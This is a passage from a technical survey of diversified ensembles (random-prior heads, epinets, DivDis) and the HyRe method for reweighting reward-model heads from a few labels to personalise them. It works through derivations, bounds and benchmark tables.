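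That result raises a difficulty for reward models. Samples from a Bayesian posterior differ where data are scarce and converge as data accumulate. If annotators permanently split 50–50 over a kind of response, enough labels should lead every head to predict 50–50, rather than leading half the heads to each side. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that heads can capture individual annotators. In their synthetic test with conflicting annotators, a larger prior scale gave each head a sharper decision boundary, and the best-matching head agreed more closely with an annotator absent from training. They used a scale of 100 in all their preference experiments and found it robust across datasets. (This number depends on the size of the random network's outputs, so it is not comparable with the scales in the table.) A plausible explanation is that strong priors keep the heads apart on new responses even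 where the training labels, taken together, would lead to a compromise.

### The cost of 100 heads

In Lee and colleagues' shared-base ensemble, one small trainable network produces the trainable part of all the heads, and a second, frozen network of the same shape produces all their priors. Each network has a single hidden layer of 128 units, so an extra head adds only about 128 weights to each. For a reward model with 2 billion parameters, 100 heads add 550,000 parameters, or 0.03 per cent. Time and memory rise by less than 1 per cent.

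Every head is a weighted sum of the same 128 learned features and 128 random ones, all of which depend on the same backbone, so no head can use a detail of the response that the backbone has discarded.

The epinet goes further and does without separate heads. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network to an existing one and give it a random index z, a list of numbers from a normal distribution. The combined output is

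f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + prior(φ(x), z),

where φ(x) stands for features from inside the base network. To make a prediction:

1. The base network processes the input once and passes its features to the epinet.
2. The program draws a value of z, which plays the part of choosing an ensemble member.
3. The learned part and the frozen random part each compute a correction from the features and z.
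4. The program adds both corrections to the base output, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for as many members as it needs.

During training, a stop gradient prevents the epinet's errors from changing the features it receives, so a developer can add an epinet to a finished model without retraining the model. Each draw of z gives a complete predictor, and a fixed set of draws can serve as an ensemble.

### What an epinet measures

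Osband and colleagues judge such models by their joint predictions, meaning the probabilities they give to several labels at once. In their example, a drawing could be a rabbit or a duck, and a model gives each label 50 per cent. If people are evenly split over the drawing, two independently chosen people will both say "rabbit" with probability 25 per cent. If everyone agrees but the model has too little data to tell which animal they see, that probability is 50 per cent, and the first person's label determines the second. An ordinary network gives the same 50 per cent for a single label in both cases. An ensemble can represent the second case by having half its members output "rabbit" and half "duck". Adapting with a few labels requires this kind of prediction, because each label must change what the model predicts for the next.

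On ImageNet, an epinet added to a ResNet classifier gave much better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 separately trained ResNet-50s, with fewer parameters than two of those ResNet-50s combined. Its ordinary accuracy was about the same as that of the ResNet alone. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark built on synthetic classification data, also reports that adding random priors was crucial for improving on the joint predictions of plain ensembles.

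For ordinary predictions, designs that save compute are not always as accurate as separate networks. Lee and colleagues compared uniform ensembles of 100 small networks on three regression tasks, testing on the most extreme 10 per cent of inputs. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, so lower is better.

| Design | Building energy use | Robot arm | Power plant output |
|---|---|---|---|
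| Separate networks | 0.166 | 0.451 | 0.292 |
| Shared base | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.298 |
| Epinet | 0.140 | 0.482 | 0.307 |

The cheap designs were better on the first task and worse on the other two, clearly so for the robot arm.

### Ensemble size and collapse

To find out how many heads are useful, the researchers drew random subsets from one trained set of 100 and tested them on ten RewardBench datasets. They measured accuracy with the heads weighted equally, and again after using 20 labelled examples per dataset to give the better heads more weight.

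| Heads | Equal weights | Weighted with 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| 25 | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 93.7% |

Most of the gain comes from the first 25 heads. Going from 25 to 100 adds 0.2 points with equal weights and 0.6 points with labels, probably because averaging has little error left to cancel after 25 heads, while a larger set still gives more options to select from using the labels. Since extra heads require so little computation, there is no strong reason to stop at 25.

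Adding heads is useless if they all compute the same function, which is called collapse, because every weighting then gives the same predictions. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) mentions an edge case in which the loss is convex in the weights, so all members converge to the same solution. This happens, for example, with linear heads on a frozen backbone, trained with a penalty on large weights. Using a different prior for each head helps even then, because it gives each head a different best solution.

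Lee and colleagues say they have no general guarantee against collapse and rely on priors because these work in practice. A developer can check for complete collapse without labels by measuring how often the heads disagree on target inputs. In Lee and colleagues' reward model, individual heads disagreed with the ensemble on 13 to 28 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Disagreement is only a minimum requirement, because random functions also disagree and nothing in this training makes any head follow a rule that a user would recognise.

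### Training heads to differ

*Diversify and Disambiguate*, or DivDis, an earlier method from the same research group, aims its diversity at the inputs that matter. Lee and colleagues give the network labelled source data and a collection of unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

1. the usual loss of every head on the source data, so that each stays in the near-optimal set;
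2. the mutual information between each pair of heads on the target inputs;
3. a penalty on each head whose overall mix of labels on the target inputs differs from the expected mix.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent. Suppose the target pictures show equal numbers of cows and camels, with backgrounds unrelated to the animal, and the first head follows the animal rule.

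| Second head | Agreement with the first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also follows the animal rule | 100% | 0.69 |
| Gives the opposite answer every time | 0% | 0.69 |
| Follows the background rule | 50% | 0 |
| Always outputs "cow" | 50% | 0 |

A method that rewarded only disagreement would favour the head in the second row, which reverses every answer. But that head uses the same feature as the first, so it adds no new interpretation of the data. Rewarding independence favours the background rule, which uses a different feature. Independence also permits the useless head in the last row, so the objective includes a third term to exclude it.

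To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, collects labels for the top few (usually 16), and keeps the head that classifies the most of these inputs correctly. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a vehicle, one label chosen this way was enough to choose between two heads, compared with about 32 labels for randomly chosen inputs. A developer can sometimes choose without target labels by looking at a heat map of the image regions each head relies on. For example, if the task is to recognise trucks, the developer can reject a head that relies on the digit.

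The paper also gives a bound for random labels. If the best of N heads has an error rate lower than the next best by Δ, then

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

labels are enough to find it with probability 1 − δ. For two heads with a gap of 0.5, that is about 35 labels for 95 per cent confidence. Having 100 heads raises the number only to 66, but narrowing the gap to 0.1 multiplies either number by 25. Distinguishing two heads that are about equally good is expensive, though mistaking one for the other then does little harm.

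### What DivDis achieved

The main test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the training data, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
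| One ordinary model | 7.0% |
| Ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of two, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

In the third row, using labels to choose between two ordinary ensemble members gained almost nothing, because neither member relied on the bird. The comparison favours DivDis in one respect, since only DivDis trained on unlabelled pictures that included waterbirds on land.

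The comparison on Camelyon17, the tumour dataset whose test images come from an unfamiliar hospital, is fairer because the rival methods also used unlabelled images. DivDis reached 90.4 per cent and the best rival 86.7. On a fully correlated version of a language task, in which negation words predicted the label, DivDis scored 71.5 per cent on the worst group and the best rival 40.5. On the fully correlated image tasks, DivDis with 4 target labels also did better than two other methods with 128.

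CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, was harder. On its standard task, where the label is hair colour and the misleading cue is gender, DivDis reached 55.0 per cent on the worst group. The best rival reached 81.1, but choosing its settings required knowing each validation picture's group. When the researchers tuned every method for average accuracy instead, the best rival fell to 40.6 per cent and DivDis stayed at 55.0. On four fully correlated versions with other attributes, DivDis scored between 67.1 and 85.6 per cent. It did worse than ordinary training at predicting wavy hair (67.1 against 71.9), so separating the heads can make results worse when the rule learned by ordinary training is already decent.

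DivDis's gain was also small on the chest X-rays with drains. The chance that the model ranks a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain above a healthy one rose from 0.717 to 0.737.

Finding more than two interpretations is also difficult. In images made of four blocks, each of which predicted the label perfectly, four heads easily learned the handwritten digit (99.4 per cent accuracy) but hardly learned the hardest block. Their best accuracy on that block was 53.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 68.7 per cent for a model trained directly on it.

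### Later tests

The most thorough examination, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains heads to give different answers on the unlabelled data. Which works better depends on how often the misleading cue matches the correct answer in those data. DivDis, which trains heads to be independent, does best when the cue matches half the time, and D-BAT does best when it never matches. Away from its best case, each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy.

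In the cow example, if the unlabelled pictures contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal rule and the background rule always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is then 0.69, the maximum, so DivDis penalises the heads most for learning the two rules it should find. If a quarter of the pictures show the animals on their usual backgrounds, the penalty is only 0.13. The argument for independence over disagreement therefore holds only when the cues are roughly unrelated in the target data, which a developer can't easily check without labels.

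Benoit and colleagues found three further limits:

- **The pretrained network matters a great deal.** Going from the best network to the second best cost up to 20 points, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably show which network to use.
- **The best network depends on the unlabelled data.** In a test of D-BAT, one selection of unlabelled images gave a simple network 89 per cent and a ResNet 57. Another selection gave them 55 and 77.
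- **More heads did not help.** On fully correlated Waterbirds, with a weaker pretrained network, DivDis scored between 48 and 52 per cent with anything from two to five heads, and its performance fell with much larger numbers.

The researchers always picked the best head using the true answers, so poor selection cannot explain these failures. They also prove that, for n target inputs with two possible labels, there is a set of 2n − 1 heads in which any two agree on at most half the inputs, yet none is more accurate than guessing. Training heads to disagree therefore does not guarantee that one of them will learn the desired rule. DivDis works when the network's biases already make that rule one of the easier alternatives to learn.

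Later methods try to loosen these conditions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) trains heads to disagree confidently on only some inputs, so that they are not forced to differ where the cues agree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of unlabelled inputs.

### Chance or training

Random priors need no target data and don't change the training objective, but the differences they create are undirected. Trained disagreement is meant to produce differences that matter on the target inputs, but it can reduce accuracy. In the reweighting paper, Lee and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that explicit diversity penalties in early experiments could overpower the training data and produce diverse but inaccurate heads. In the DivDis paper, Lee and colleagues found that differences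 between seeds alone were too small to cover the near-optimal set, but the ensembles in that comparison had no random priors.

Both papers used Camelyon17, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. A shared-base ensemble with random priors scored 75.2 per cent even after reweighting, while DivDis scored 90.4 per cent with the advantage of unlabelled images. For preferences, the better choice may depend on the annotators. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) trained ensembles on labels from people who disagreed, sometimes preserving the differences between members and sometimes suppressing them, and found that the better setting depended on the structure of the disagreement.

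## Reweighting an ensemble with a few labelled examples

Once the heads of an ensemble differ, a developer has to find out which of them suit the target distribution. Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe), which Lee and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026, changes only how much weight each head gets in the ensemble and leaves the network itself unchanged.

### The algorithm

For an ensemble of K heads, HyRe has four steps:

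1. Give every head the same weight, 1/K.
2. Run the adaptation set through the network once and add up each head's losses. Call the total for head k L_k.
3. Set each weight w_k in proportion to exp(−L_k/τ), and scale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. For a new input x, predict with the weighted sum of the heads' outputs, Σ w_k f_k(x).

The loss is the 0-1 error in classification and preference tasks (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) and the squared error in regression. The temperature τ controls how strongly the losses affect the weights, and Lee and colleagues set it to 1 by default.

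Suppose three heads have labelled five pictures of cows and camels, and a sixth picture arrives without a label.

| Errors on five labels | exp(−errors) | Weight | Probability of "cow" for the new picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 90% |

With equal weights, the average probability is 67 per cent and the ensemble outputs "cow". With HyRe's weights it is 38 per cent, so the output changes to "camel".

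Each additional error multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 relative to the others. In a large ensemble, this shifts the weight less sharply than the table suggests. If 10 of 100 heads make no errors, 40 make one and 50 make two, the share of the ten heads with no errors rises from 10 to 32 per cent of the total weight, while the 40 heads with one error still hold 47 per cent.

The ensemble's preference also depends on the size of the heads' outputs. If the heads output raw reward scores, a head with 11 per cent of the weight that favours one response by 8 points counts for more than a head with 84 per cent that favours the other by 1 point.

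### Why the weights are exponential

The formula is a compromise between two aims, low loss on the adaptation set and staying close to the starting weights π_k. Choose the weights that minimise

Σ w_k L_k + τ · KL(w‖π).

The first term is the weighted average of the heads' losses. On its own, it would put all the weight on whichever head happened to do best, even after very few labels. The second term, the KL divergence from the starting weights, makes such concentration costly. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one head to another must leave the total unchanged, so L_k + τ ln(w_k/π_k) has to be the same for every head. Solving for the weights gives

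w_k ∝ π_k exp(−L_k/τ),

which is HyRe's formula when the starting weights are equal.

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) give a separate justification for using KL divergence. They require an update to be coherent, meaning that processing two batches of data one after the other must give the same result as processing them together. The exponential rule meets this requirement because exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−a) × exp(−b). They prove that, within a broad class of measures of distance between distributions, only KL divergence gives a coherent update.

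Many plausible rules fail this requirement. Suppose a developer multiplies each head's weight by its accuracy on every new batch. One head gets one of two labels right in each of two batches, so its weight is multiplied by ½ × ½ = ¼. Another gets both right in the first batch and both wrong in the second, so its weight falls to zero. If all four labels had arrived together, both heads' weights would have been multiplied by ½.

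The formula becomes Bayes' rule when τ is 1 and the loss is the negative log of the probability that a head assigned to the correct label. With other losses, statisticians call it generalised Bayesian updating.

The same formula has a separate history in online learning, where it is called Hedge or exponential weights. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes a learner that, in each round, distributes weight over a set of experts and then sees their losses. The learner aims to lose little more than the best expert, even if an adversary chooses the losses. As τ approaches zero, Hedge turns into Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the experts with the lowest loss so far. This works well when the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but an adversary can exploit it by making two experts fail in turn, so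 that the learner always switches to the one about to fail.

Both lines of theory concern the average loss of the heads, as if the system picked one head at random for each prediction, whereas HyRe combines the heads' outputs. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) distinguishes these two kinds of predictor. For squared error, the combination's loss is never higher than the heads' weighted average loss. A weighted majority vote is wrong only where heads with at least half the weight are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the heads' weighted average error rate. This bound is weak, but votes usually do much better in practice.

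### What the coherence theorem leaves open

Lee and colleagues describe HyRe as the unique coherent way to update ensemble weights from a loss, which is true only once someone has chosen the loss and its scale. The theorem then fixes the exponential form, but it does not determine whether to use 0-1 error or another loss, or τ = 1 rather than τ = 5. Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can multiply the loss by any positive number, and they offer several ways of setting that number without recommending one.

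The problem of scale is clearest in regression. If a model predicts lengths, changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies every squared error by 10,000. At a fixed temperature, the weights then become far more concentrated, although the task has not changed.

The argument also requires losses that add up over examples. HyRe can use any performance metric, but some metrics, such as the F1 score, only make sense for a whole batch. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a head's F1 scores on two batches do not determine its score on both together.

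McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that such weights are beliefs in the ordinary Bayesian sense if and only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, apart from its scale and a term that is the same for every head. HyRe's 0-1 error on two-way labels meets this condition. The formula assigns a factor of 1 to the label a head predicts and exp(−1/τ) to the other label. These factors sum to 1 + exp(−1/τ) whichever label the head predicts, so dividing by the sum turns them into probabilities. At τ = 1, the probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent.

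HyRe with 0-1 error and τ = 1 is therefore Bayesian updating under the assumption that one head is right and each label independently contradicts it with probability 27 per cent. An earlier method for choosing among models makes the same kind of assumption explicitly. It multiplies a model's weight by (1 − ε)/ε for every correct answer, as described in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025). Setting ε to 0.27 reproduces HyRe's weights.

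Adding a term that depends only on the label does not work for every loss. One exception is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels is 1.37 for a head that outputs 0 or 100 per cent and 1.56 for one that outputs 50 per cent, and no such term can make these sums equal. McAlinn and Takanashi would treat weights based on this loss as a decision rule, whose temperature needs its own justification.

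### Choosing the temperature

The temperature τ can be interpreted in terms of the assumed rate of contradiction, which makes Lee and colleagues' ablation easier to understand. They varied τ for an ensemble of 100 reward model heads and averaged accuracy over ten RewardBench datasets. With equal weights, the ensemble scored 92.4 per cent.

| τ | Labels assumed to contradict the right head | Accuracy, 1 label | Accuracy, 5 labels | Accuracy, 20 labels |
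|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost none | 92.9% | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| 1 | 27% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 38% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.9% |

The choice of temperature seems to make little difference. The default does best with 20 labels, but temperatures from 0.5 to 2 come within 0.3 points of it, which is about the size of the error bars. The default implies that the best head for a user is wrong on 27 per cent of pairs, which is probably too pessimistic. If that head is wrong on about one pair in ten, the matching temperature is 0.46.

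At τ = 0.01, labels beyond the first do not help. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the weights collapsing onto a single head, but 0-1 errors produce many ties, and tied heads share the weight equally. If 100 heads were each right 90 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, about 90 would have made no errors after one label, 59 after five and 12 after 20. With more labels, the remaining heads are better but there are fewer to average, and these effects probably cancel out.

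Statisticians have not settled on the best way to set the scale. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) notes that existing methods pursue different objectives. One method repeatedly resamples the data and picks the scale at which the stated uncertainty is right as often as it should be, which would be unworkable with five labels. Lee and colleagues judge temperatures by the accuracy of the predictions. That is sensible for a predictor, but it does not mean that a head with a weight of 0.84 has an 84 per cent chance of being the right one.

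### Counting errors or measuring confidence

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. It seems more informative than 0-1 error, which treats a head that was barely right the same as one that was confidently right, but its lack of an upper limit is a problem.

One head might be right on four of five labelled examples, with a loss of 0.1 on each (a probability of about 90 per cent), and confidently wrong on the fifth, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.001. A second head that outputs 50 per cent every time is useless.

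| | Mostly right head | Head that always outputs 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cross-entropy | 4 × 0.1 + 6.9 = 7.3 | 5 × 0.69 = 3.5 |
| Weight from cross-entropy | 2% | 98% |
| Errors | 1 | 2 or 3, if a coin breaks ties |
| Weight from 0-1 error | 73% or 88% | 27% or 12% |

One bad mistake outweighs four good answers. A single mislabelled example would do the same damage to a head that was confidently right.

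Lee and colleagues compared the two losses on three RewardBench datasets. One contains questions that a chatbot should decline, another harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the third tests refusals. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Labels and loss | Questions to decline | Harmless requests | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 82.8 | 88.9 |
| 1, cross-entropy | 62.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
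| 1, 0-1 error | 60.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| 5, cross-entropy | 62.6 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| 5, 0-1 error | 69.1 | 89.3 | 94.0 |
| 10, cross-entropy | 62.3 | 87.5 | 93.2 |
| 10, 0-1 error | 71.3 | 90.3 | 95.2 |

With one label, cross-entropy beats 0-1 error on two datasets and ties it on the third, as expected if confidence carries extra information. With more labels, cross-entropy hardly improves, while 0-1 error continues to gain. Cross-entropy never does worse than the unadapted ensemble here, although Lee and colleagues write that it degrades performance. The results are consistent with their explanation that cross-entropy settles too quickly on a few heads.

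Although 0-1 error does better on average, its benefit depends more on which examples the developer happens to label. On the questions to decline, the standard deviation between repeats with ten labels was 6.3 points for 0-1 error and 1.7 for cross-entropy. A modified cross-entropy might close part of the gap in average performance, since capping each loss or raising the temperature would limit the damage from one confident mistake.

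### What five labels can establish

Finding the best of 100 heads takes far more than five labels, as the DivDis bound already suggested. A slightly tighter bound follows from two standard tools in Alquier's tutorial. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded numbers lies far from its true mean. By the union bound, the chance of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their separate chances.

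Compare the best head with a rival whose accuracy is lower by a gap Δ. For each label, subtract the best head's error from the rival's. The result is −1, 0 or 1, and its mean is Δ. The rival can draw level or take the lead only if the average over n labels is zero or less, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). With 99 rivals that are all at least Δ behind, the chance that any of them catches up is at most 99 × exp(−nΔ²/2). Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

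n = 2 ln(1980)/Δ².

HyRe's weights respond much sooner. The best head makes about nΔ fewer errors than the rival, so at τ = 1 its weight is typically exp(nΔ) times the rival's.

| Gap in accuracy | Labels to find the best head with 95% confidence | Typical weight ratio, 5 labels | Typical weight ratio, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,518 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 4.5 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 12 | 22,000 |

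Five labelled examples shift weight away from heads that are wrong half the time, but they hardly separate a head with 90 per cent accuracy from one with 80 per cent. If those two heads make independent mistakes, the less accurate one will match or beat the other on five examples 51 per cent of the time.

The label counts are sufficient numbers and can be pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality assumes the least favourable spread of differences, and two heads that agree on most inputs vary less than that. But online learning theory offers no more comfort for such small adaptation sets. De Rooij and colleagues give the standard guarantee for Hedge: over n rounds, the expected number of errors exceeds the best expert's by at most

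τ ln K + n/(8τ).

For 100 heads and τ = 1, the bound is 4.6 + n/8 extra errors. After five labels it is 5.2, which is more than the five errors that are possible. The temperature that minimises the bound depends on n. It is τ = 1 at about 37 labels, where the bound is 9.2 extra errors.

HyRe can still help with few labels because removing weight from the worst heads and averaging the rest is much easier than finding the best head. This also explains why gains vary across datasets, since a few labels help most where many heads are very wrong.

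### How many heads remain in use

Lee and colleagues measure how far the weights have concentrated with the effective number of heads,

K_eff = exp(−Σ w_k ln w_k).

It is 100 when 100 heads have equal weights and 1 when a single head has all the weight. It is 1.7 for the three heads in the first example, which have weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

After 20 labels, the effective number of heads averaged 43.1 out of 100 over 21 RewardBench datasets. It was lowest, at 21.5, on a set of adversarial comparisons, where the top head had 24 per cent of the weight. It was highest, at 75.8, on a set of C++ programs, where no head had more than 1.5 per cent. Reweighting produced the largest gains on the datasets where the weights were most concentrated.

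Some of this concentration is due to chance. Suppose all 100 heads were equally good, each wrong on 10 per cent of pairs, with independent mistakes. Some heads would make no errors on 20 labels and others would make three or four, so HyRe would give them different weights and the effective number would fall to about 59. The effect is smaller in practice because real heads share many of their mistakes, but a low effective number still doesn't prove that HyRe has found specialists.

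On the dataset about refusing offensive requests, one head got every pair right and another got every pair wrong. The effective number was still 57.5, so the extreme heads were probably outliers in an ensemble that mostly did well.

### Choosing which examples to label

A developer with a pool of unlabelled inputs can use the current weights to choose which input to label next. This is called active learning. In the ideal case, where one of 100 heads is exactly right and each label rules out half of the remaining heads, seven labels are enough to find it, because 2⁷ = 128.

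Wrong answers sharply increase the number of labels needed. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses the simple remedy of repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the paper's bound is roughly 220 labels for 100 heads. Repetition works only if the errors are independent, but a person whose stable taste differs from the best head's will give the same answer each time.

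Lee and colleagues tested two ways of choosing:

- **Entropy** picks the input on which the weighted ensemble as a whole is least certain.
- **BALD** subtracts the heads' own average uncertainty from that of the ensemble. It picks inputs on which the heads are individually confident but disagree.

If every head outputs 50 per cent, the entropy is at its maximum but BALD is zero, because neither answer would help distinguish between the heads. If half the heads are certain of one answer and half are certain of the other, both measures are at their maximum. In theory, BALD should therefore waste fewer labels. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

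| Labels | Random | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| 10 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| 20 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 40 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 89.0 |

With a single label, choosing actively was worse than choosing at random and slightly worse than not adapting at all. With ten or more labels, it was better by 0.2 to 0.9 points. BALD did not show the expected advantage over entropy.

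A likely reason for the poor start is that the most contested input is often unusual, and the head that gets it right may do worse than others on ordinary inputs. If one head were right apart from random noise, choosing which inputs to label would not bias the result. But when every head is imperfect, actively chosen labels favour heads that are accurate on disputed inputs, so the guarantee that weight will eventually concentrate on the heads with the best overall accuracy no longer applies directly.

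Kay and colleagues developed CODA, a method for choosing one model from a collection of classifiers. It gets more from each label by also using the unlabelled inputs. CODA first estimates how often each model confuses one category with another by comparing the model with the consensus of all the models. It then requests the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, and updates the estimates. On 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80 per cent of the time. Earlier methods often needed several hundred or several thousand labels.

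These numbers are far below the bound of 1,518, partly because a near-best model is good enough and partly because the consensus provides information before the first label. The consensus may not offer the same advantage for personal preferences. If a user disagrees with most annotators, it favours the wrong heads, and the first labels are needed to correct that.

### Mixed labels and rival rules

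Users may supply examples from more than one kind of task. Lee and colleagues simulated this by mixing labels from a mathematical reasoning dataset with labels from the harmless requests that sound dangerous. They report that HyRe recovers 97 per cent of the gain from adaptation when only a tenth of the labels come from the target dataset. The table shows where that figure comes from.

| Share of labels from mathematics | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on harmless requests |
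|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 85.9% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 84.2% |

With a tenth of the labels, reweighting gains 26.4 of a possible 27.2 points (97 per cent) on mathematics, but only 1.7 of a possible 4.2 points (40 per cent) on the harmless requests. The label-count bound suggests this may be because the wrong heads perform very badly on mathematics, so a few labels are enough to demote them, while smaller differences between heads take more labels to detect.

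The middle row shows that a single weighting can suit both datasets fairly well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about users who contradict themselves, for whom no weighting would satisfy all the labels.

HyRe also did well against other ways of combining heads. In one comparison, a majority vote was right 83.7 per cent of the time, and HyRe was right 83.9 per cent of the time with one label, 85.7 with five and 87.7 with 40. GEM, a method that searches for the weights with the lowest error on the labelled examples, reached 84.5 per cent with 40 labels. HyRe with one label was therefore still behind GEM with 40, although Lee and colleagues write that HyRe with one to five examples beats all earlier methods. With equal numbers of labels, HyRe is clearly ahead, probably because a free search over 100 weights can fit 40 labels in many ways, most of which do not generalise. The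 weights are thus underspecified too, and HyRe avoids much of this problem by allowing only one set of weights for any given set of losses.

Giving more weight to confident heads, without using any labels, reached only 68.4 per cent. This is unsurprising because the heads have large random parts, so their confidence on a new input may have little to do with the training data.

### What no weighting can do

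HyRe's weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so the combined output lies between the lowest and highest outputs of the heads. The ensemble's coverage therefore limits what reweighting can achieve. If every head scores response a above response b, so does every weighted combination.

A combination of heads can be better than any of its members. If three heads judge three preference pairs and each gets a different pair wrong, their majority vote is still right on all three. Lee and colleagues estimated how much reweighting could help by using the test answers to find the best weights for each RewardBench dataset. For their three reward models, the best weighting scored 90.0, 93.1 and 97.2 per cent, 0.8 to 1.4 points more than the best single head. The remaining errors, between 3 and 10 per cent, are a rough estimate of what reweighting these heads cannot correct, however many labels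 a user provides.

Heads can disagree a great deal and still leave gaps. A toy example from the same paper shows how, with three heads that give these probabilities of "yes" for three inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Head B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Head C | 50% | 50% | 50% |

No weighting can change the output for the third input. The probabilities of "yes" for the first two always add up to 100 per cent, so no weighting can give a user "yes" for both. Lee and colleagues suggest finding such patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the main independent directions in which the heads' predictions vary. The analysis needs no labels, so a developer can run it before meeting any users.

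Going from 100 heads to 1,000 would raise the number of labels from 1,518 to only about 1,980, but more heads of the same kind may add nothing new. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also uses reward heads with random priors, and tests them by choosing the best of 16 answers to questions about images. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 56.1 per cent with 10 heads, 56.5 with 20 and 56.6 with 100. Lee and colleagues suspect that poor coverage is also why reweighting failed to help under several real distribution shifts.

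A developer has to look at the heads' errors to detect a lack of coverage, because the weights depend only on the differences between the heads' losses. The weights stay equal whether every head gets all five labels right or every head gets all five wrong. A head with a true accuracy of 90 per cent makes two or more mistakes on five random labels only 8 per cent of the time, so if every head makes at least two, the ensemble probably contains no head that good. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that the ensemble does contain such a head, because among 100 heads that guess at random, about three will get all five labels right.

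## Adapting reward models to individual users

Lee and colleagues designed HyRe mainly for personalisation, where the adaptation set is a few preference pairs labelled by one user. They tested this on 32 preference datasets, treating each as one user, although none of them records the preferences of a single real person.

### What stands in for a user

The 100 heads of a 2-billion-parameter reward model were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, without any information about who preferred which response. The heads were then adapted to each of the 32 targets separately.

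| Collection | Datasets | What one "user" is |
|---|---|---|
| Elix | 5 | a reading level, from elementary school to expert |
| PERSONA | 10 | an invented person with an age, job, religion and habits |
| Anthropic HH | 2 | a criterion, either helpfulness or harmlessness |
| RewardBench | 15 | a kind of task, such as Rust programs or requests to refuse |

The ten personas come from a pool of 1,000, and each has 200 preference pairs. One is a retired paediatrician. Another is a one-year-old boy who loves to play with his food, and it is hard to know what responses he would prefer from a chatbot. The RewardBench categories have even less to do with personal taste, since whether a program works doesn't depend on the user's preferences.

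Targets like these make it easy to check whether adaptation worked, but they are probably more consistent than people. The main result is a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy across the 32 datasets. The average gains on RewardBench are much smaller in percentage points, although adapting with ten labels per dataset removed about 20 per cent of one ensemble's errors.

### One to five examples

Lee and colleagues write that HyRe beats the best reward models of its size on RewardBench with one to five labels per dataset. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

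| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
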